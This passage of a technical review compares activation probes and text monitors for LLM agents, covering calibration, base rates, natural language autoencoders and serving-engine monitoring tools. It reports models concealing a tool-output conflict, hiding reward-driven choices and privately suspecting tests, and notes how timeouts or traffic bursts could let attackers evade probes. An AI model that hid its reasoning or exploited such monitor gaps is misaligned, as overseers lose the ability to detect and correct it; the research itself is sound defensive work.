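| High-stakes requests, ROC-AUC | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Detected at the 5% limit | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| Detected at the 10% limit | 67% | 65% | 74% |
| Refusals, ROC-AUC | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
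| Detected at the 5% limit | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Detected at the 10% limit | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| Injections, ROC-AUC | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
| Detected at the 5% limit | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Detected at the 10% limit | 58% | 53% | 58% |
| Browser tasks, ROC-AUC | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 |
| Detected at either limit | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

Activations clearly helped to predict refusals. With the false positive rate limited to 5%, the activation monitor caught more refusals than the text observer and had a lower actual false positive rate, 1.8% against 4.7%. Some of the test requests appeared in the training data, but on the 762 that didn't, the combined monitor's detection rate was still 8 percentage points higher than that of text alone. The gain may be because the hidden states came from the model whose refusals Gao wanted to predict, while the larger Qwen model was predicting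 the behavior of another model.

The improvement on high-stakes requests is larger but less convincing, because the text observer used only word patterns. On the same kind of task, McKenzie and colleagues had found that a language model reading the text detected more cases than their best probe at a 1% false positive rate. Gao's 8-point gain at the 10% limit could also be due to chance.

Adding activations to the text did not reliably improve monitoring on the agent tasks. In the injection study, the text-only and combined monitors made identical decisions at the 10% limit on all 38 cases in which the agent followed the attacker at least once. On browser tasks, the combination raised the ROC-AUC by 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.057. Gao had planned for at least 40 positive injection cases, and both agent studies used one layer of one fairly small model. A different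 layer, a larger agent or more cases could change these results.

An activation monitor could still be worthwhile because it takes little compute. Recording the layer's activations caused no measurable delay for a single request and slowed a batch of eight by 0.067%, whereas the text observer needed three forecasts from a model twice the agent's size. At the 10% limit, the activation monitor caught 20 of the 38 injection cases and the text observer caught 22, with similar false positive rates. The activation monitor probably uses less compute overall, but Gao didn't measure the total for either monitor.

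### What happened when scores became alarms

Gao had set a standard of 80% detection at both limits, and no monitor met it. A second activation monitor for injections, which averaged the hidden states over the whole request, had a ROC-AUC of 0.92 on individual attempts but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit.

These two results are compatible. If six of 100 harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 94 score below every harmful case, the ROC-AUC is 0.94. But any threshold that allows at most five false alarms is above every harmful case's score, so the monitor detects none of them. The few highest-scoring harmless cases determine the threshold, but they have little effect on ROC-AUC because it weights every pair of harmful and harmless cases equally.

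Training a monitor for the best ROC-AUC can make it a worse alarm at low false positive rates. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe specifically for false positive rates below 10%. Its ROC-AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false positives. A similar attempt for the 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

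Setting a threshold also takes dozens of harmless examples. The strictest choice is the highest score among the harmless calibration cases, but even that is too low if all of those cases happen to score low. Suppose 5% of harmless cases score above some value. The chance that 59 independent calibration cases all fall below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 59 cases, an operator can therefore be 95% confident that the false positive rate will be at most 5%. A 10% limit at the same confidence requires 29 cases. The browser task had only 23, so Gao's procedure set no threshold and raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false positive rate of zero would be misleading.

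Even with enough calibration examples, a threshold can miss its target false-alarm rate if conditions change. For injections, Gao had 100 harmless calibration cases and set the threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate at the fifth-highest score. On the test, the activation monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of at least 14 false alarms would have been 0.17%. The user tasks were new, but the benchmark, agent and type of attack were the same, so even this modest shift raised the false-alarm rate to nearly double the intended rate.

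Averages can also hide where errors are concentrated. At the 5% limit, both of the text observer's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging service Slack, where its false positive rate was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall.

### Many chances for a false alarm

False alarms build up over an agent's steps as they do over the tokens of a long prompt. If each of n harmless steps has a probability p of triggering an alarm, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

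1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm at each step, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. Keeping it at 5% over ten steps would require a rate of about 0.5% per step. Independence is a strong assumption, since the same odd feature of a task might trigger an alarm at every step. If false alarms always repeated in this way, the rate for the whole task would stay at 5%. The error rate per step is therefore not enough to predict how many tasks a monitor will interrupt.

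In the injection results, Gao counts a false alarm if any harmless attempt in a set of up to ten triggers the monitor. This suits a system that retries tasks, but most users run a task once. When Gao used only the first attempt at each case and reset the thresholds, the text observer caught 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5% limit and the combined monitor caught 2. The sample is small, but there is no sign that using up to ten attempts had hidden a benefit from activations.

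### When one action in 10,000 is harmful

False positive limits of 5% and 10% are far too loose for an agent that rarely does anything harmful. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions with a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million actions, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, about 0.9%, are real.

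| False positive rate | False alarms per million actions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

Better detection hardly changes this. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful actions would add five real alarms to a total of about ten thousand. The false positive rate has to fall a hundredfold, to 0.01%, before half the alarms are real, and such a low rate is hard to verify. It takes about 30,000 independent harmless cases, by the same calculation that gave 59 for a 5% limit, while Gao's largest calibration set had 372.

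A cascade can reduce false alarms if its two monitors make different mistakes. Suppose a text monitor reviews the 10,094 alarms, confirms 90% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 46% are real. If both monitors flag the same harmless actions, most of the false alarms remain. Whether the probe and the text monitor raise false alarms on different actions therefore matters more in a cascade than whether the probe is more accurate.

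### Reasoning that never reaches the transcript

How well a text monitor works depends on how much of the model's reasoning is written down. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Under that definition, the evidence can include internal signals as well as written reasoning. AISI cautions that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

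There are signs that models' transcripts are becoming harder to monitor. Drawing on AISI's tests of unreleased models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well a model can reason without writing anything out and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains, both indirect measures of monitorability. The first ability improves with better base models, and reinforcement learning can increase the second. OpenAI expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent, though it calls both measures imperfect.

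Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that this makes monitors that inspect activations more urgent. A decline in written reasoning does make a working activation monitor more valuable, but it doesn't show that hidden states contain what the text leaves out in a form that people can extract.

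### Turning a hidden state into words and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) provides some of the best evidence that activations add information to the visible transcript. A natural language autoencoder describes a hidden state in writing, so the description can include things nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe tests only for one thing its designers chose in advance.

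It consists of two language models that start from the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single hidden state h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to reproduce the hidden state. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

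A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's loss to the loss from always guessing the average hidden state. If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the fraction is 0.7.

An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text up to a given token. This gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

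The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true, and the verbalizer often invents details. For example, it named a source that a text about Korean historical records didn't mention. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. An alarming sentence that appears in only one description is therefore poor evidence.

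### Unspoken suspicion of a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But the descriptions of its hidden states included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

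Because nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the signal changed when that belief should have changed. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and had a language model judge whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model's judgments 97% of the time.

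In a first comparison of tests with real use, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text.

Next they took a direction associated with being tested and added it to the model's hidden states or subtracted it from them. The share of flagged transcripts rose and fell as predicted on all six evaluations, including some where the text contained no sign of suspicion. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The share fell or stayed the same every time, though several of the differences were within the noise.

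Together, the checks are good evidence that the descriptions track something real about test awareness, but the share of flagged transcripts is not the probability that the model believes it is being tested. Flagging a transcript if any of 50 descriptions mentions a test also creates more chances for a false alarm, just as monitoring an agent over many steps does.

The signal can also miss what the text states openly. Across the whole blackmail test, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own words did. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from a long response, but even tokens right beside an explicit mention of a test often gave no sign of it. The researchers note that asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test might work just as well, though they didn't compare the two methods. Their objection to asking is that the model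 could work out the answer only when asked, or could lie.

Another experiment tested whether the descriptions captured something that affects behaviour. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description at one token of the system prompt to say that even numbers brought a penalty. They then reconstructed hidden states from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's own hidden state at that token. This increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random vector did. The result is causal evidence that this one representation affects behaviour, but the behaviour was fragile and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

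### Why an audit can use what a live monitor cannot

The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens of output. The researchers consider longer transcripts impractical to describe in full, and long agent sessions easily exceed 10,000 tokens. Describing only the sample of 50 tokens still takes about 25,000 tokens of output, and the sample may miss the step that matters.

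An auditor can accept this drawback because audits cover a few chosen transcripts, usually after the event. False leads also do less damage, since the auditor can check each one before acting on it. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating Russian as the user's real first language long before it answered. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English while their responses remained in the original language. These examples confirmed the explanation independently of the descriptions.

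Sometimes the transcript already shows the misconduct, and the hidden states mainly help explain why it happened. In one test, researchers rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, which anyone could detect by comparing the tool's output with the answer. Descriptions of the hidden states also indicated that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method of tracing its computation supported this. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers don't think the model had planned to deceive.

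A live monitor has to score each action before the agent carries it out, using a threshold fixed in advance. Natural language autoencoders are too slow for this, and nobody has measured whether their false positive rate on ordinary agent traffic is low enough to detect rare events. An audit using them could instead identify what a monitor that needs less compute should detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that linear probes might also detect a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested, and a probe can score every token. The probe would still need thousands of harmless sessions to set its threshold and a capable text monitor as a comparison.

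## How serving engines expose attention and hidden states, and at what cost

A live monitor can score only what the software running the model makes available. Researchers usually work with Hugging Face Transformers, a Python library that can return a model's attention matrices and hidden states along with the text it generates. Companies that serve many users use a serving engine such as vLLM, which gets much of its speed from never storing an attention matrix.

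### Why the full matrix never exists

FlashAttention (Dao et al., 2022) computes an attention head's output in blocks. For each block, it reads a few keys and values and adds their contribution to two running totals.

In the earlier example, the row for "it" had scores of 2 for "chicken", 1 for "road" and 0 for "it" itself. Suppose the values for these three words are the single numbers 5, 2 and 1, and the first block contains "chicken" and "road".

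| After block | Sum of exponentials | Sum of exponentials × values |
|---|---|---|
| "chicken", "road" | 7.39 + 2.72 = 10.11 | 7.39 × 5 + 2.72 × 2 = 42.39 |
| "it" | 10.11 + 1 = 11.11 | 42.39 + 1 × 1 = 43.39 |

Dividing the second total by the first gives 3.91, the same output as an ordinary softmax. The weight on "chicken" would be 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67, but the program discards the 7.39 before it finishes computing the 11.11. It never computes the final weights, so a monitor cannot copy them.

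Batching causes a different problem, because the engine processes tokens from many requests in one pass, and requests join and leave at every step. Suppose one step contains three prompt tokens from request A, which has 512 tokens already processed, and one token from request B, which has a 30-token prompt and 40 tokens already processed. Rows 1 to 3 of the batch are tokens 513 to 515 of A, and row 4 is the eleventh token of B's answer. At the next step, row 4 may belong to another request. Khatri (2026) points out in *Undercurrent* that a monitor has to work out again at every step which request and token position each row belongs to.

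Engines also record a fixed sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph, and replay it without returning to Python. Research tools typically read a model's layers by attaching Python functions called hooks, but these hooks don't run during replay.

### How glassbox avoids forming the score matrix

Red Hat AI introduced glassbox, a plugin that extracts attention features inside the engine, in a March 2026 preview post for the vLLM blog. Its main idea is that many properties of a matrix can be found by multiplying it by vectors, which doesn't require having the matrix. For the score matrix S = QKᵀ and a vector v,

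S v = Q (Kᵀ v)

Suppose two tokens have queries of 2 and 3 and keys of 1 and 4, again as single numbers. S has the rows (2, 8) and (3, 12), and multiplying it by v = (1, 1) gives (10, 15). The shortcut adds the keys to get 5, then multiplies each query by 5, which also gives (10, 15).

The table compares the two methods for one head, with 4,096 tokens and queries and keys of length 128.

| Method | Multiplications | Intermediate numbers |
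|---|---|---|
| Form S, then multiply by v | 2.16 billion | 16.8 million |
| Compute Kᵀv, then multiply by Q | 1.05 million | 128 |

Glassbox estimates the largest singular values of S, which measure how strongly each of the matrix's separate patterns contributes. This requires several products with both S and its transpose, but even 30 products would take 31 million multiplications, about a seventieth as many as the direct method.

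The shortcut leaves out the causal mask used in decoders. In the example, the 8 is the first token's score for the second. The model never uses this score, so the singular values of S partly describe scores that don't affect the output.

The post demonstrates the method on OPT-125m, a very small model, using one head per layer and one prompt. It tracks the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest. This ratio is high when one pattern dominates. Between steps 16 and 64 of the answer, it fell from 14.1 to 12.5 in layer 1 and from 12.2 to 5.3 in layer 3, and stayed between 1.2 and 1.6 in layer 7. Red Hat AI attributes the fall in layer 3 to the growing variety of the text. The matrix also grew over this period, from 38 tokens at step 32 to 70 at step 64, so length could partly explain the fall.

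### The harder case after the softmax

Most of the monitors in earlier sections use attention weights rather than raw scores. The same shortcut doesn't work for weights, because the softmax exponentiates each score before summing.

Glassbox gets around this by running FlashAttention's block-by-block computation with a vector it chooses in place of the values. In the example above, replacing the values 5, 2 and 1 with 1, 0 and 0 gives 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67, the weight on "chicken". A vector with 1 for every token of a document and 0 elsewhere would give the total attention to that document. Lookback Lens's lookback ratio and Attention Tracker's focus score both need such totals, but glassbox's features include neither measure.

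This saves memory but not computation, because the program still has to calculate every score and repeat the pass when it needs further products. Calculating the scores takes about a billion multiplications per head for 4,096 tokens. The two-thousandfold saving in the table applies only to features of the raw scores.

### Sampling and records

An operator chooses which heads glassbox monitors and how often. In the example configuration, glassbox extracts most features every 32 generated tokens and the more demanding ones every 64. After the engine runs its normal attention step, glassbox reads the keys from the cache and combines them with queries it has been collecting, since the cache doesn't keep queries.

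A longer interval between records reduces computation but delays the alarm. If the model makes something up at step 33, the next record comes 31 tokens later, at step 64.

Each record contains the request, layer, head, step and text length, plus a few summary numbers. One record from the demonstration replaces a 38 × 38 matrix of scores with four singular values and three figures derived from them. Glassbox can write these records to a file or send them as OpenTelemetry spans, a standard format that many monitoring dashboards accept.

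When Red Hat AI announced glassbox, it had not yet tested whether the features track hallucinations or other failures, and it gave no figures for the slowdown. It was still experimenting with ways to let a classifier stop a request.

### Later results from the same team

*Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, July 2026) tested features of the kind glassbox calls routing features. It did so offline, passing benchmark questions with prewritten right and wrong answers through each model. The results therefore concern how a model processes a given answer, not what happens while it generates a wrong answer itself.

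Conductance, one of their features, measures how much attention crosses between two groups of tokens, relative to the total for the smaller group. A low value means that attention is concentrated in a bottleneck, and a high value means that it is widely spread.

On the HaluEval benchmark, answer length alone separated wrong answers from right ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.96, because nearly all the long answers were wrong and nearly all the short ones were right. Dahlem and colleagues corrected for this by comparing answers of similar length. The best-performing features then scored 0.66 to 0.79 on five newer models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Even these scores rest mostly on answers of middling length, the only range with many right and many wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, results were close to chance.

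The signal also changed direction. Wrong answers tended to have low conductance on HaluEval but high conductance on MedHallu, a set of medical questions, so an alarm tuned to one would tend to flag correct answers on the other. The reported scores use whichever direction fits the labels. Dahlem and colleagues estimate that an operator would need 50 to 100 labelled examples to set the direction. The features contain some signal, but these results don't support using them as a ready-made hallucination alarm.

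The paper also proves that singular values can't distinguish an attention matrix from its transpose, which reverses every connection. This matters less in a decoder, because the causal mask rules out the reversed matrix.

### Three other tools

vLLM Hook, DMI-Lib and Undercurrent capture the underlying values instead of summarising attention. DMI-Lib comes from Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. Khatri's Undercurrent and version 1 of vLLM Hook both date from November 2026.

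| Tool | What it captures | Measured slowdown | How it matches values to requests | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM Hook v1 | Queries, keys, hidden states | No figure | Capture settings attached to each request | Observe, or change hidden states |
| DMI-Lib | Nearly any internal value, but not attention weights under FlashAttention | 0.4–6.8% offline, about 6% online | List of requests and tokens prepared before each pass | Observe |
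| Undercurrent | Hidden states, outputs of attention and feed-forward steps | Lost in measurement noise on a laptop; no GPU figure | Recalculates the owner of every row at each step | Observe, or stop the request |

vLLM Hook recomputes attention from the saved queries and keys, and only for the heads a monitor needs. This is efficient for Attention Tracker, which uses a single row per head. With 41 heads, 4,096 tokens and keys of length 128, the scores take about 21 million multiplications, far fewer than one complete matrix for one head. Ko and colleagues describe the decoding overhead as small. The analysis runs after the model's forward pass, so the surrounding application has to act on the score.

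DMI-Lib copies each value to a reserved area of GPU memory, then moves it to CPU memory in the background. The first copy is part of the CUDA graph, so the engine can keep replaying the graph. With seven recording points per layer, DMI-Lib slowed offline processing by 3.6% on average, compared with 46.9% for ordinary PyTorch hooks. In the online test, recording every layer's hidden states raised the time per token for Llama 3.1 8B from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

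In the same test, the first version of vLLM Hook increased the wait for the first token from 12 to 34 milliseconds to 152 to 252 milliseconds at one request per second. That version copied values synchronously and prevented CUDA graph replay. The later Version 1 keeps the graphs by default, so these figures shouldn't be applied to it.

Overhead also stays low only when the engine records a moderate amount of data. When Yu and colleagues switched off FlashAttention and enabled all 325 recording points, including the attention matrices, overhead rose to between 575% and 726%. The connection between the GPU and main memory was too slow for that much data, and a larger buffer only postponed the delay. Recording can also change the model's output slightly, because capturing queries and keys stops the compiler from merging certain operations, which changes rounding at 16-bit precision.

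DMI-Lib exports data but has no documented way to stop a request. ProjectDMX, the project behind it, lists "from observation to action" among what seem to be planned extensions.

vLLM has a built-in option too, but it serves a different purpose. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that it supplies training data for small draft models, which speed up a large model by guessing its next tokens. It saves hidden states only for the prompt, so it can't monitor an answer as it develops. The first version writes them to disk and makes the engine wait. Four layers of an 8,000-token prompt take 268 MB, far more than a probe needs if it reads only the last token at one layer.

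### Stopping a request in time

Undercurrent is the only one of the three with a built-in way for a probe to stop a request. A probe can run inline, where generation pauses until the probe returns a result, or in the background, where it can only observe. In a GPT-2 demonstration, an inline toxicity probe scored an insulting prompt 0.991 and ended the request after one token.

In vLLM, generation stops slightly later, because the engine finishes the current step before it checks for cancelled requests. Khatri says to expect at least one extra token, and a few under heavy load. An application that must not show or execute anything unsafe therefore needs to hold back the output until the probe has cleared it.

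The overhead in real use is still unknown. Khatri measured overhead only for GPT-2 on a laptop processor, where each token took about 47 milliseconds. Eight inline probes, each a small neural network, added 1.28 milliseconds, or 2.7%. Adding the same amount to the 7.0 milliseconds that Llama 3.1 8B needed in DMI-Lib's test would be an 18% slowdown. Extracting and preparing the data can also take longer than scoring it, as with LEMON.

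The vLLM part of Undercurrent is experimental. It supports one minor version of the engine and has been validated only with a single model worker. It also requires CUDA graphs to be off, which itself slows generation.

### When the monitor fails

A monitor can crash, take too long or receive more data than it can handle, so the operator has to decide in advance what happens to the request. Undercurrent lets operators give an inline probe a time limit and a fallback. Failing open means generation continues without a score, and failing closed means the request stops. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed for safety checks where unchecked text would be worse than an incomplete answer.

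If a probe times out on 1% of requests, failing closed refuses 1% of ordinary traffic, which is 20 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final cascade. Failing open leaves that 1% unmonitored, and an attacker who learns that very long prompts cause timeouts can use them to avoid the probe. Most services would do better to send these requests to a separate text monitor and stop them only if that monitor also fails. An agent can wait for the text monitor's result before making its next tool call. The log should record the probe's score as missing, because a zero would make an unmonitored request look safe.

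After five failures in a row, Undercurrent's circuit breaker logs a warning and switches the probe to a mode with no time limit. The probe can still stop requests, but there is no longer a fallback, and generation waits until the probe finishes. In vLLM this delays every request in the batch, so a probe that hangs could stall the service. For a safety check, switching to another monitor at this point would be safer.

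Background monitors usually fail by losing data. Khatri tested a probe that took 100 milliseconds per value, about twice as long as the model took per token. When the software could discard values, the probe processed about half of them and generation did not slow down. When the software had to keep every value, generation slowed by 53%. DMI-Lib offers a similar choice and can drop the newest requests first. An attacker could exploit this by sending a harmful request during a burst of traffic, so high-risk requests should have priority. DMI-Lib also allows this.

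The most dangerous failure is a normal-looking score computed from the wrong data. In vLLM's version of Llama, a layer returns its feed-forward output and the running sum separately, to be added later. If these are (1, 2) and (5, 1), the hidden state is (6, 3), but a simple hook captures only (1, 2). A probe trained in Hugging Face on vectors like (6, 3) would produce meaningless scores with no error message. Khatri guards against this by running the same prompt through vLLM and Hugging Face and requiring their hidden states to agree to within 0.1%. Operators should repeat a test like this after every engine update.

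### Who has access, and which models have attention to read

All of these tools have to run where the model runs. Someone who uses Claude or Gemini through an online interface receives text and can't read hidden states or attention weights. Anthropic and Google DeepMind can use probes because they operate their own models. A customer who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company also lacks this access unless the host installs the monitor. The customer could run the text through another model, as *AgentDecept* did with Gemini's actions, but would then record only the second model's hidden states and attention weights.

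Some architectures have no attention weights to expose. In a linear-attention layer, each token adds its key multiplied by its value to a fixed-size memory. If one token has key 2 and value 3, and another has key 1 and value 4, the memory holds 6 + 4 = 10. A later query of 0.5 reads out 0.5 × 10 = 5. The memory doesn't record that 6 came from one token and 4 from the other. Someone who saved every key and value could work out each token's contribution, but these contributions can be negative and needn't sum to 1, so a monitor trained on softmax weights couldn't use them. State-space layers, such as Mamba's, also carry a fixed-size memory forward, and they let parts of it fade as new tokens arrive.

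Such layers are now common in widely used open models. The Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5 are a form of linear attention. The vLLM blog describes NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2 as a hybrid of Transformer and Mamba, and in April 2026 it covered new support for serving such hybrids across separate machines.

Other recent models use sparse attention, which keeps the softmax but applies it to fewer tokens. Examples are DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and MiniMax M3, which vLLM began serving in June 2026. Glassbox's shortcut for raw scores would be misleading for these models, because Q(Kᵀv) includes every pair of tokens, even those the model skipped. Tools that record hidden states avoid this problem, since all these designs still pass a vector for each token from layer to layer.
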